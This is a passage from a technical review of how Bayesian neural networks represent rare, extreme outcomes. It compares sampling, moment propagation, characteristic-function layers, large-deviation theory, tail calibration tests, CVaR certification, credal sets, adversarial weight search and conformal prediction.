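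Mutual information distinguishes these two posteriors, but it is over five times higher for the one with the moderate minority, in which no network gives harm a probability above 0.1. A user who treats high mutual information as a warning of extreme predictions would worry about the wrong posterior. Wang and colleagues also found that different measures of the same set of predictions can perform very differently when used to reject uncertain cases and detect unfamiliar inputs.

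### Risk aversion and the value of more data

Disagreement between networks can make repeated use more or less dangerous, depending on how the losses add up. If each harm adds the same loss, the unanimous and split posteriors are equally bad, with one expected harm in 100 uses. If a single harm would bankrupt the operator, the unanimous posterior is worse, with a 63% chance of bankruptcy instead of 1%. If the damage equals the square of the number of harms, the split posterior is worse, with an expected damage of 100 instead of 1.99.

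Ordinary risk aversion gives large losses more than proportional weight, and a decision-maker can include this in the loss function ℓ. For a single use, the two posteriors still rank equally, because the outcome has the same distribution under both. The same holds for any rule that depends only on that distribution.

Someone might still prefer the unanimous posterior because its probability of harm is not in dispute. This is aversion to ambiguity rather than to risk, and expected utility does not account for it. Bengio and colleagues more cautiously estimate harm from a plausible theory that predicts a lot of it, so the small minority in the split posterior can determine the estimate. Credal sets, which are sets of candidate probability distributions, also preserve the disagreement.

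The posteriors differ most in what a user can learn. Suppose each use brings a benefit of 1 unit and each harm does 200 units of damage. A single use has an expected value of 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1 unit, so someone who plans to use the system once should not do so under either posterior. Under the unanimous posterior, someone who plans to use it 100 times should not do so either, because no outcome at this input can change the estimate.

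Under the split posterior, one use reveals whether the input is dangerous. The first use still has an expected value of −1, but in 99% of cases it shows that the other 99 uses are safe, and each of those brings 1 unit. The plan of trying once and continuing only if the input is safe therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × 99 − 1, or about 97 units. If a harm means a loss of 20,000 units instead, the first use has an expected value of about −199 and the plan is no longer worthwhile. A harmless simulation that reliably shows the result in advance would then be worth 99 units under the split posterior and nothing under the unanimous one.

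Joint predictions also matter when a system keeps learning, even if its predictions are scored one at a time. After a harm, the next prediction should stay at 0.01 under the unanimous posterior and jump to 1 under the split one. If the system has stored only the number 0.01, it doesn't have enough information to choose between these updates. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that systems that update as data arrive must retain much of the information about the joint distribution to keep their later marginal predictions accurate.

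### Which versions of the argument survive

If the software computes the whole posterior predictive, Bayesian averaging does not hide the extremes from a single decision made by expected utility, because the average includes rare weight settings.

Reducing the distribution over outcomes to a mean and a variance loses information unless the distribution's shape is known. This is a problem for methods that assume a Gaussian shape to save computation, and for users who read a standard deviation as if it came from a Gaussian. Using only the mode of the posterior is worse, because it removes all disagreement between networks.

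Even a perfect posterior predictive for each input is insufficient when one unknown network governs many outcomes, or when the user can learn before acting again. Adding the variance between networks supplies only some of the missing information. Keeping the sampled networks, or at least their separate predictions, preserves that information to the extent that the sample covers the posterior.

*Safe Probability* (2016) offers a way to decide how much of a predictive distribution to keep. Someone who only needs an expected value can leave the rest of the distribution unspecified, but a distribution that is safe for one kind of prediction can be terrible for another. A user with one decision to make may therefore need only a single number, while a developer who doesn't know how others will use the predictions should keep more.

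The concern about local errors also holds, but it is a criticism of how researchers test models rather than of the mean and variance. A method, Bayesian or not, can output a complete distribution at every input and score well on average, yet still be badly wrong at a few inputs.

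## Measured errors in the tails

### Counting samples

The obvious way to estimate a rare probability from sampled networks is to count them. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives the standard rule: the share of samples that fall in a region estimates the region's posterior probability. If the samples are independent and the true probability is p, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

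√((1 − p)/(Np))

where N is the number of samples. Estimating a probability of 10^−6 to within 10% therefore takes about 10^8 samples. At the one hour per sample that HMC needed on CIFAR-10, a single chain would have to run for more than 11,000 years.

With 1,000 samples, the estimated probability of a region that holds 10^−4 of the posterior is zero about 90% of the time. When a network from the region is sampled, the estimate is at least ten times too high. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that when a probability p is below 1/N, estimating it by counting hits among N samples is less accurate than always answering zero. Answering zero gives an error of p, while counting gives a root-mean-square error of about √(p/N), which is larger.

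### When averaging does better than counting

The software can average the probabilities that the sampled networks give to an extreme event, instead of simulating outcomes and counting the extreme ones. The benefit depends on how much the networks disagree.

Suppose that every network predicts a Gaussian outcome with standard deviation 1, and that the networks' means are themselves spread around 0 in a Gaussian. The event is an outcome above a threshold, set so that the exact posterior predictive gives it a probability of 10^−6. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes:

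| Standard deviation of the networks' means | Networks needed when averaging | Outcomes needed when counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^8 |
| 0.1 | about 27 | 10^8 |
| 1 | about 450,000 | 10^8 |

In the first two rows, the rare event comes mostly from noise, and nearly every network provides useful information about it. In the last row, rare weights dominate the average. About half of the 10^−6 comes from networks whose means are more than 3.5 above the centre, and only about one network in 4,300 is that far out. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, so most runs underestimate the probability and a few greatly overestimate it. In the extreme case, where each network gives the event a probability of either 0 or 1, the average is the fraction of sampled networks that give it a probability of 1.

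This problem affects ordinary test scores too. In *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, Agrawal and Domke (2025) prove that simple averages of the predictive density can be extremely noisy even if the samples come from the exact posterior. The noise gets worse as the test data differ more from the training data. In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding and mitigating difficulties in posterior predictive evaluation*, Agrawal (2024) reports that the signal-to-noise ratio falls exponentially with this mismatch, the number of uncertain quantities and the size of the test set. Adaptive importance sampling can help by drawing more often from the settings that matter for the estimate and giving those draws smaller weights to compensate.

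### Moment propagation

Some methods avoid sampling by calculating how uncertainty in the weights spreads through a layer. The most common, moment propagation, passes only means and variances from one layer to the next and treats the result as Gaussian.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson et al., November 2026) compares several methods. Deterministic variational inference (DVI) tracks the covariances between units, which takes computation proportional to the cube of the layer's width. A diagonal version ignores them. Covariance propagation (CovProp) calculates the covariances from a series and needs at least four terms to be more accurate than DVI. These methods work on deep networks in principle, but their errors accumulate, and DVI's predictions are badly distorted after five layers.

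The Gaussian assumption relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian. When the units are rarely active, the approximation is good near the centre but poor in the tails. For example, the summed output of ten independent copies of the earlier ReLU unit, whose total input had mean −2 and standard deviation 1, has a mean of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.24. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 2 with a probability of about 5 × 10^−16. But the actual sum exceeds 2 whenever any one unit does, which alone has a probability of 3 × 10^−4. The Gaussian therefore underestimates the tail probability by a factor of more than 10^11, even though its mean and variance are exact.

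### Characteristic functions, step by step

Thompson and colleagues replace the mean and variance with the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(itX) for every real t, where i is the square root of −1. It contains the same information as the probability density of X and is convenient for sums, because the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions.

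For one layer of ReLU units with independent Gaussian weights, the calculation at an input x goes as follows:

1. Find the distribution of each unit's total input z. It is Gaussian, with mean m = Σμⱼxⱼ + μ_b and variance s² = Σσⱼ²xⱼ² + σ_b², where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the unit's weights and of its bias b. Its characteristic function is φ(t) = exp(imt − s²t²/2).
2. Apply the ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and moves all negative values to zero. The new characteristic function is ½[1 + φ(t) + i(H(t) − H(0))].
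3. Multiply the results for all units, after replacing t with vt for a unit with output weight v. Multiply by e^(itc) to add the output constant c. The output weights and the constant are fixed numbers.
4. Apply an inverse Fourier transform, which turns the characteristic function back into the probability density of the network's output.

H in the second step is the Hilbert transform of φ, which multiplies the density of z by −i where z is positive and by i where z is negative. Adding iH to φ therefore doubles the positive half and cancels the negative half, and the remaining terms put the lost probability at zero. For Gaussian weights, H has a formula, so the step needs no numerical integration. For the units in the example above, the step puts 97.7% of the probability at exactly zero, which no Gaussian can represent.

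Training usually does not need the fourth step. With a Gaussian, Poisson or Gamma likelihood, the average log-likelihood in the evidence lower bound depends only on a few values and slopes of the characteristic function. Classification has no such formula, so Thompson and colleagues optimise a lower bound instead.

### Small average errors, large local ones

Thompson and colleagues trained networks with their own method and then applied all the propagation methods to those same networks, to separate errors in propagation from errors in training. The networks had layers of 8 to 256 units and were trained on data about the energy use of buildings. All methods got the mean right, but DVI and CovProp underestimated the tails. The distances mentioned earlier, 0.017 on average and 0.064 at the worst input, are between DVI's predictions and those from sampling in the network with 128 units per layer.

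The worst errors occurred where data were scarce. In another test, a network learned a sine curve from 30 points, none of them between −1 and 1. All the methods agreed with a reference of 100,000 samples outside this gap, but DVI and CovProp underestimated the uncertainty inside it, where only the characteristic-function method still matched the reference.

### French motor claims

The largest errors came from a data set of French motor insurance claims. The network had a fixed layer followed by a Bayesian layer, each with 16 units, and it predicted the logarithm of the average claim. The likelihood was Gamma, a skewed distribution that insurers often use for claim sizes.

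Thompson and colleagues varied a driver's claim-history score, where scores above 100 indicate an accident-prone driver. At a score of 140, both DVI and an average over 1,000 samples understated the chance of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of 10^8. The sampled estimate matched the characteristic-function result only with 10^11 samples.

The table of Gaussian outcomes above shows how averaging can fail, and a Gamma likelihood makes the problem worse. With a shape parameter of 1, a network that predicts an average claim of 2,000 euros gives a claim above 80,000 euros a probability of 4 × 10^−18. A network that predicts an average of 8,000 euros gives it a probability of 5 × 10^−5, about 10^13 times as high. A few networks with unusually high predictions can therefore account for almost all of the average probability, and 1,000 samples may include none of them.

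The factor of 10^8 compares each estimate with the fitted model's own tail probability, not with how often drivers made such claims. The tail probability was very likely well below one in a thousand, because 1,000 samples would otherwise have been unlikely to miss it by so much. The error would matter to an insurer if it turned a probability of 10^−4 into 10^−12, but much less if both were negligible.

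On held-out claims, which test predictions against real outcomes, the characteristic-function method had a better log-likelihood than all its rivals, by 0.069 per claim over DVI and by 0.115 over the worst of them. Its advantage over DVI was 40.7 per claim on the largest 0.1% of claims, which account for more than half of the overall advantage (about 0.04 of the 0.069). With sampling, going from 10 to 100,000 samples took nearly 280 times as long but closed only 36% of the gap on the largest 1% of claims.

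These scores are evidence that the other methods' tails were too thin. They are weaker evidence that the new method's tail is right, because scoring only the largest claims also favours a method that exaggerates the risk of large claims.

### Where the exact calculation did not win

Thompson and colleagues ranked eight methods by log-likelihood on eight standard regression data sets. The deep ensemble had the best average rank, 2.63, but used 1.9 times as much computation. The characteristic-function method tied for second at 2.75 with diagonal moment propagation, which keeps only means and variances. Knowing the exact shape of the output distribution therefore gave no clear advantage in an average score.

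For image classification, they attached each method to the features of a network that someone had already trained:

| Method | CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10 calibration error (%) | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic functions | 3.14 | 0.790 | 2.45 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary network | 5.56 | 0.782 | 2.50 | 0.169 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.29 | 1.109 | 1.32 | 0.149 |
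| Moment propagation (DVI) | 7.94 | 0.847 | 1.45 | 0.159 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.84 | 0.809 | 1.90 | 0.160 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.42 | 0.880 | 3.17 | 0.249 |

With 100 classes, the new method was the best calibrated, although an ordinary network had a slightly better log-likelihood. With ten classes, the new method had worse calibration and log-likelihood than DVI and the Laplace approximation.

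The method gives the exact output distribution only for one Bayesian layer with fixed weights before and after it, and only if the units are independent. Thompson and colleagues call its inability to track correlations its greatest limitation. The result is also exact only for the approximate posterior, so any error in that approximation remains. In the gap of the sine test, for example, the method correctly calculated the output distribution for independent Gaussian weights, but such weights often give too little uncertainty between clusters of data.

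Wu and colleagues address a related problem in deeper networks by propagating cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and continues with terms that are zero for a Gaussian. They tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, in which the last hidden layer indicated whether a value exceeded 3. Tracking the first three orders of cumulants took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times too small for that many samples to detect, and the method beat all its rivals until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times too small.

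In that work, however, the tail is over random inputs to a network with fixed weights, whereas a posterior has random weights and a fixed input. The accuracy guarantees also hold only for networks with random, untrained weights. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

### Why finite networks have heavier tails

Under the prior, the outputs of a Bayesian neural network are Gaussian if its hidden layers are infinitely wide, but not if they are finite, even if every weight is Gaussian. For a fixed hidden layer, the output is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by constants, so it is Gaussian, with a variance κ that depends on how active the hidden units are. In a finite network, κ differs from one draw of the weights to the next, so the output is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians.

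Such a mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. If κ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the overall variance is 1, but an output above 5 is about 39 times as likely as under a single Gaussian with that variance. κ varies less in a wider layer because it is an average over more units, but each layer added to the network brings its own random variation.

*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives the exact output density for finite ReLU networks and finds that width makes the output more Gaussian, while depth makes its tails heavier. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, prove that the hidden units' tails also become heavier with depth. Both results concern the prior. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at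 the Unit Level* (2018) left an interpretation for the posterior to future work.

Theorems that a wide network is close to Gaussian do not rule out heavy tails. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a probability of 10^−6 by 10 units adds only 10^−5 to this distance, but it can account for almost all of the probability of an extreme event.

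### Large deviations

Large-deviation theory deals directly with rare events. For a network with n units per hidden layer, it gives the approximation

P(output/√n ≈ y) ≈ exp(−n × I(y))

where the rate function I(y) measures how improbable the value y is. If the output were Gaussian with variance κ₀, the rate would be y²/(2κ₀). Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, use a different rate for finite networks:

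I(y) = minimum over κ of [y²/(2κ) + J(κ)]

J(κ) is the rate for a hidden layer that produces the variance κ instead of the typical κ₀. An extreme output can come from unusual output weights, an unusually active hidden layer, or both. The minimum corresponds to the most probable combination, which dominates the tail.

For a single hidden layer of linear units, J(κ) = ½[κ/κ₀ − log(κ/κ₀) − 1]. Suppose κ₀ = 1 and the output is about 5.7 standard deviations from the mean. With 32 units, y is 1, the most probable κ is 1.62, and the rate is 0.377, compared with 0.5 for a Gaussian. To leading order, the output is therefore about 50 times as likely as under a Gaussian. With 256 units, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.4.

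In deeper linear networks, the rate for very large outputs grows as |y|^(2/(L+1)), where L is the number of hidden layers. It grows as |y| with one hidden layer and as the square root of |y| with three, compared with y² for a Gaussian. The tails therefore get heavier with depth even without nonlinear units.

Papagiannouli and colleagues checked the theory by drawing 10 million random ReLU networks with one hidden layer at each of four widths, from 32 to 256 units. The observed tail frequencies came closer to the predicted rates as the width grew. They estimated the frequencies by counting, so the simulations can't measure probabilities far below 10^−7.

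The theory also extends to the posterior, where the rate is the prior rate plus the training loss, up to a constant. The data then change which hidden layers are most probable, an effect that a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance cannot reproduce. But this result multiplies the training loss on the rescaled outputs by the width n, so the data have more influence as the network gets wider. The result therefore does not directly describe the ordinary posterior of a network trained on a fixed data set.

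The simulation of this modified posterior used 128 units and six training points from a step function. At an input outside the training range, the sampled outputs had a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and the theory accurately predicted where their distribution would peak. This confirms the theory for the centre of the posterior predictions but not for their tails. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) extends the theory to convolutional networks, and *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) treats the network's output as an entire function of its input.

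### Tests against real outcomes

An accurate calculation of the model's tail is useful only if extreme outcomes occur about as often as the model predicts, and checking this takes many independent cases. If 0.1% of outcomes should exceed a predicted level, measuring the actual share to within 10% of its value takes about 100,000 cases. If one in a million should exceed it, the same precision takes about 100 million. Most tests therefore stop at moderately extreme levels.

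Rainfall data are plentiful enough to measure errors further into the tail. Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, predicted daily rain on a fine grid from coarse weather data. For each method, they calculated a level that only 0.1% of outcomes should exceed. With dropout, 25.5% of outcomes exceeded it in Florida and 14.4% in California. With a deep ensemble of five networks, 25.0% exceeded it in Florida.

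Najafi and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that sampling-based methods are structurally unable to capture heavy tails. Each of the five networks predicted a single amount of rain with no noise distribution, so the "99.9%" level was roughly the highest of five numbers. Even if real rainfall followed the same distribution as those predictions, it would exceed the highest of them one time in six, or 17%. Dropout used 30 passes, which lowers this figure to 3%, so its failure is harder to attribute to the number of samples. But dropout also lacked a noise distribution, which a proper posterior predictive includes.

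The test does show the effect of treating disagreement between networks as the whole uncertainty. A network that Najafi and colleagues trained directly to predict the 99.9% level was much better at detecting extremes. In Florida, its predicted level reached 200 millimetres in 1,598 of the 2,111 cases with at least that much rain, while an ordinary network predicted that much in only 88. Even so, on wet days in Florida, rain exceeded the predicted 99.9% level about 15 times as often as it should have.

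A model can also pass an overall calibration test but fail in the tail. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) check two properties. Outcomes should exceed a threshold as often as predicted, and those that do should follow the predicted distribution above it. For example, a quarter of them should fall in the top quarter of the predicted tail, measured by probability.

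The tests used eight regression data sets, with the threshold set at the level that 10% of the training outcomes exceeded. An ordinary network had an average calibration error of 4.8 percentage points over the whole distribution and 17.4 points in the tail. Its predicted rate of outcomes above the threshold was within 1.3 points of the actual rate, so most of the tail error came from predicting how far above the threshold those outcomes would fall. Recalibrating the whole distribution lowered the overall error to 3.5 points but the tail error only to 16.5. Recalibrating the tail separately lowered the tail error to 13.6.

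Part of the 17.4-point error is probably due to chance. One of the data sets, on house prices in Boston, has about 500 rows. A tenth of them were used for testing, and about a tenth of those, or five outcomes, would lie above the threshold. With so few outcomes, even a perfect forecast would show an error of about 14 points on average. The improvement from 17.4 to 13.6 is better evidence of a real problem than the size of the error.

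More flexible models are not necessarily better calibrated in the tails. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) tested wind-speed forecasts from simple statistical models, neural networks that output a distribution, and generative models. None was calibrated in the tail. Adding a penalty for tail errors during training improved tail calibration but made the forecasts worse overall.

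Standard Bayesian methods did well in some tests. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026) predicted how much computing capacity parked or passing vehicles could offer at 45 base stations. A Bayesian neural network was the best calibrated. The 95% intervals from dropout and a deep ensemble were too wide, containing 99.0% and 98.1% of outcomes respectively.

In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), 4.3% of outcomes fell below the Bayesian network's 5% level and 93.8% fell below its 95% level. After recalibration, the network was within 0.4 percentage points of the target at all seven levels tested. A deep ensemble was also close, with 4.2% of outcomes below its 5% level. Outcomes below the 5% level, or above the 95% level, should each occur one time in twenty, so a few thousand test cases are enough to detect a sizeable error.

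## Ways to represent or bound the tails

Several methods try to represent the extremes that a mean and a variance leave out, or to bound their probability. These methods address different tails. Some describe how predictions at one input vary across networks, some describe the possible outcomes at that input, and some describe the inputs on which a single network fails. Most use the prior and the likelihood as given, so they can't correct a misspecified model.

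### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

A quantile marks the point where a tail begins. For example, rain should exceed its 99.9% quantile one time in a thousand. Software can estimate a quantile by sorting samples, or a network can learn to predict it directly. For the 99.9% quantile, the training loss adds 0.999 for each millimetre of rain above the prediction and 0.001 for each millimetre below it. Training with this loss does not guarantee an accurate quantile, as Najafi and colleagues' rainfall test in Florida showed.

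A quantile also does not show how bad the cases beyond it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure, averages the worst fraction α of cases. Let X be a loss, and let the value at risk, VaR_α, be the lowest level that X exceeds with a probability of at most α. Then

CVaR_α = VaR_α + (1/α) × E[max(X − VaR_α, 0)]

For a continuous distribution, this is the average of X in the cases where X exceeds VaR_α. In the earlier example, networks A, B and C had posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and gave harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60. Across the networks, the two measures are:

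| Worst fraction of networks (α) | Value at risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.134 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.252 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Network C never affects the value at risk in this table, but it accounts for most of each CVaR.

These figures describe the tail over the network's output at one input, which differs from the tail over outcomes. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.072, so the worst 10% of outcomes include every harm, and harms make up 72% of that tail. Acting on the CVaR across networks gives extra weight to the pessimistic networks, which is a form of ambiguity aversion.

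Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is easy to compute from existing samples, but it uses only the worst fraction of them. With 1,000 sampled networks, the average of the worst 0.1% depends on a single network.

### Certified limits for Bayesian networks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, add a guaranteed margin of error to CVaR. Their method works as follows:

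1. Choose a distribution over inputs, such as random rotations of an image.
2. Draw inputs from it, draw weight settings from the posterior, and run the networks.
3. Score each output. For classification, the score is the highest probability given to a wrong class minus the probability given to the correct one, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive for an error.
4. Compute the CVaR of the scores.

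With probability at least 1 − β, the estimated CVaR is within (L/α) × ε of the true CVaR. L bounds how fast the score changes with the output, and ε bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance between the sampled and true distributions. For a single score, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

Halving α therefore quadruples the number of samples for the same margin. On handwritten digits, a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence took 2,520 samples for the overall average, 9,835 for the worst half and 38,844 for the worst quarter. At this rate, the worst thousandth would take about 2.5 billion. (The paper's text describes a gentler, inverse relation, which does not match its own table.)

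The results for pictures of clothing show why an average can be misleading:

| Alteration of the images | Average score | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Rotation by up to 15 degrees | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

All of these figures have a margin of 0.1. The average score suggests mostly correct answers, but in the worst quarter of cases the networks were confidently wrong. On handwritten digits, the worst quarter scored below −0.98.

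Both the inputs and the weights vary in this calculation, so it combines the tail over inputs with the tail over weights. The same failure rate could mean that a quarter of the networks fail on every altered image or that every network fails on a quarter of the images. Only the first case is disagreement within the posterior. The guarantee also requires independent samples, but Zhang and colleagues describe running a group of sampled networks on a group of sampled inputs, and outputs from the same network are not independent.

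Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate a lower bound on the posterior probability of networks that are safe for every input in a region. Subtracting this bound from one gives an upper limit on the probability of unsafe networks, so it addresses the tail over the network's output. The calculation has five steps:

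1. Draw a weight setting from the approximate posterior.
2. Put a small box around it, so that each weight can vary by a fraction of its standard deviation.
3. Calculate limits on what each unit can output, layer by layer, to check that every network in the box is safe for every input in the region.
4. If the box passes, enlarge it and check again until it fails. A refined version uses the gradient to enlarge the box further in directions that are likely to stay safe.
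5. Repeat for other draws, and add up the probability inside the verified boxes, counting overlaps once.

An earlier method used boxes of a fixed size, which fails when there are many weights. If the weights are independent Gaussians, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of each weight's distribution, but only about 7% of networks with 1,000 weights. With a million weights, the box would need to extend 5.7 standard deviations to contain 99% of the networks, and larger boxes are harder to verify.

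On handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes raised the average bound from 26% to 58% for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the average bound was zero for both methods. A low bound does not mean that the networks are unsafe, since the method may have failed to verify them.

The bounds behind these averages vary widely between inputs. For a network with 256 hidden units, 89% of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. For some inputs, therefore, the method can limit the unsafe tail to less than one in a thousand. But this limit applies to the approximate posterior, and the weights in this network had standard deviations of only about 0.00001, so the predictions of networks sampled from it can differ little.

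### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of candidate probability distributions. It is usually convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. At a given input, it keeps the range of predictions from all plausible networks instead of their average. If A, B and C are all plausible, the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.60. This range covers the tail over the network's output but omits the posterior probabilities within it, so it would be the same if C had a posterior probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1.

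Everything then depends on which networks count as plausible. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, include every network whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the highest one:

L(w) / L(best w) ≥ α

Networks A, B and C have relative likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0.17. A threshold of 0.4 gives a range of 0.01 to 0.02 for harm, and a threshold of 0.1 extends the upper end to 0.60. This rule needs no prior, but the user has to choose the threshold.

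A strict threshold can exclude the truth, as Löhr and colleagues show with a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten. A heads probability of 0.6 fits those tosses best, and the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it. But a loose threshold makes the sets wide even for familiar inputs. When Löhr and colleagues used the width of the sets to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the detection score fell from 0.95 at a threshold of 1 to 0.58 at a threshold of 0.2, which is close to guessing.

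*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on how to construct credal sets in a principled and scalable way. A credal set is also not guaranteed to contain the true distribution. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether it does. Failing the test is evidence that the true distribution lies outside the sets, but passing it does not prove the opposite.

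### Sets and distributions compared

Wang and colleagues tested whether sets work better than distributions when both come from the same networks. They used mean-field variational inference, dropout, deep ensembles and three other kinds of ensemble that need less computation. Each model produced four to ten predictions per input. The distribution-based version gave these predictions equal weight. The set-based version took the lowest and highest probability for each class and included every distribution within those limits.

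For each version, the researchers calculated three measures of epistemic uncertainty. They used these measures to reject uncertain cases and to detect unfamiliar inputs on 14 benchmarks, with ten runs per setting. These are the average scores for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Measure | Rejecting uncertain cases | Detecting house numbers | Detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
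| Distribution | Variance summed over classes | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Distribution | Distance from a central prediction | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Set | Generalised Hartley measure | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Set | Largest gap between upper and lower probability | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Set | Difference between highest and lowest entropy | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 |

Neither version was better overall. The Hartley measure, which reflects how many classes the set leaves open, was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The distance measure was best or tied for best at rejecting uncertain cases, but it never beat the Hartley measure by more than 0.0003. On house numbers, changing the measure within either version changed the result by about 0.05, while the best measures of the two versions differed by only 0.013.

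The Hartley measure also becomes impractical with many classes because it sums a term for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and 1,000 classes have about 10^301.

The comparison provides little information about rare networks, because both versions used the same few predictions. If those predictions came from networks drawn independently from the exact posterior, five draws would miss a group of networks with a total posterior probability of 10% in 59% of cases, and ten would miss it in 35%. In those cases, a range around the predictions would leave the group out, just as an average would.

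In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) criticize most leading credal methods for measuring only the disagreement that comes from different random starts in training. They instead train each network in the ensemble to cope with a different degree of change between the training and test data. They report that their method detects unfamiliar inputs better than earlier credal methods and is better at rejecting uncertain cases in medical data.

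Löhr and colleagues also found that ordinary ensemble members cluster around the best fit. To counter this, they initialize each network to assign nearly all probability to a particular class, then stop training each one at a different relative likelihood. This spreads out the predictions, but every member still needs its own training run and its own pass at prediction time. It is still unclear how many networks an accurate set requires.

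### Searching for networks that disagree

Instead of hoping that a sample includes the important networks, software can search for them. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, start from the epistemic uncertainty of a trained network with weights w at an input x:

∫ KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, w′)) p(w′ | D) dw′

The integral weights each alternative network's disagreement with the trained network by the alternative's posterior density. Ordinary methods search for networks with high density, but a less probable network can dominate the integral if its disagreement is large. If A is the trained network, C contributes 0.086 to the uncertainty and B only 0.001, although B's posterior probability is three times C's.

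The search runs separately for each new input:

1. Start from the trained network.
2. Change the weights to push the prediction at x towards a chosen class, and add a penalty if the training loss rises above a set limit.
3. Increase the penalty and repeat, so that the search returns to networks that fit the data.
4. Run a separate search for each class.
5. Average the disagreement over all networks found along the way, giving more weight to those with a lower training loss.

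On a small problem with two interlocking crescents of points, this method came closest to the uncertainty from a long HMC run, especially far from the boundary between the classes. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet classifiers. One test used photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, and another used unusually difficult photographs of objects within them. The ensemble consisted of separately trained networks of different sizes, and the last column uses only the original network's own predictive entropy:

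| Task | Adversarial search | Ensemble | Dropout | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects outside the classes | 0.753 | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.626 |
| Detecting difficult photographs | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.792 |
| Detecting wrong answers | 0.904 | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.867 |
| Rejecting uncertain cases | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.958 |

The search did best on three of the four tasks and about as well as the ensemble on the fourth. All these results come from the method's inventors, and no one else seems to have tested it since.

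For ImageNet, the search changed only the last layer. With this restriction, running it on both sets of unusual photographs took less compute than training one more ensemble member. But prediction normally needs a search for each of the 1,000 classes at every new input, so total compute grows with the number of inputs.

The method addresses the tail of the distribution over the network's output at one input. It can find a dangerous alternative that sampling would miss, but it is much less reliable at estimating how probable that alternative is. Schweighofer and colleagues bound the error for samples from a known distribution that covers all the important regions. In practice, they use whatever networks the search passes through, weight them by training loss and a user-set temperature, and cannot know whether the search has missed a region.

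A low training loss also does not measure how much of weight space behaves the same way. In a flexible network, the search may, for almost any input, find a function like Gelada and Buckman's g, which fits the training data but is wrong elsewhere. If that function occupies only a tiny volume of weight space, the search will overstate the uncertainty.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes that should contain the actual one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any predictive model, Bayesian or not. A common version has four steps:

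1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Score how badly each actual outcome fits the model's prediction, for example as one minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the limit.
4. At a new input, include every outcome whose score would not exceed the limit.

With 99 examples, the limit is the 90th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution as those examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit.

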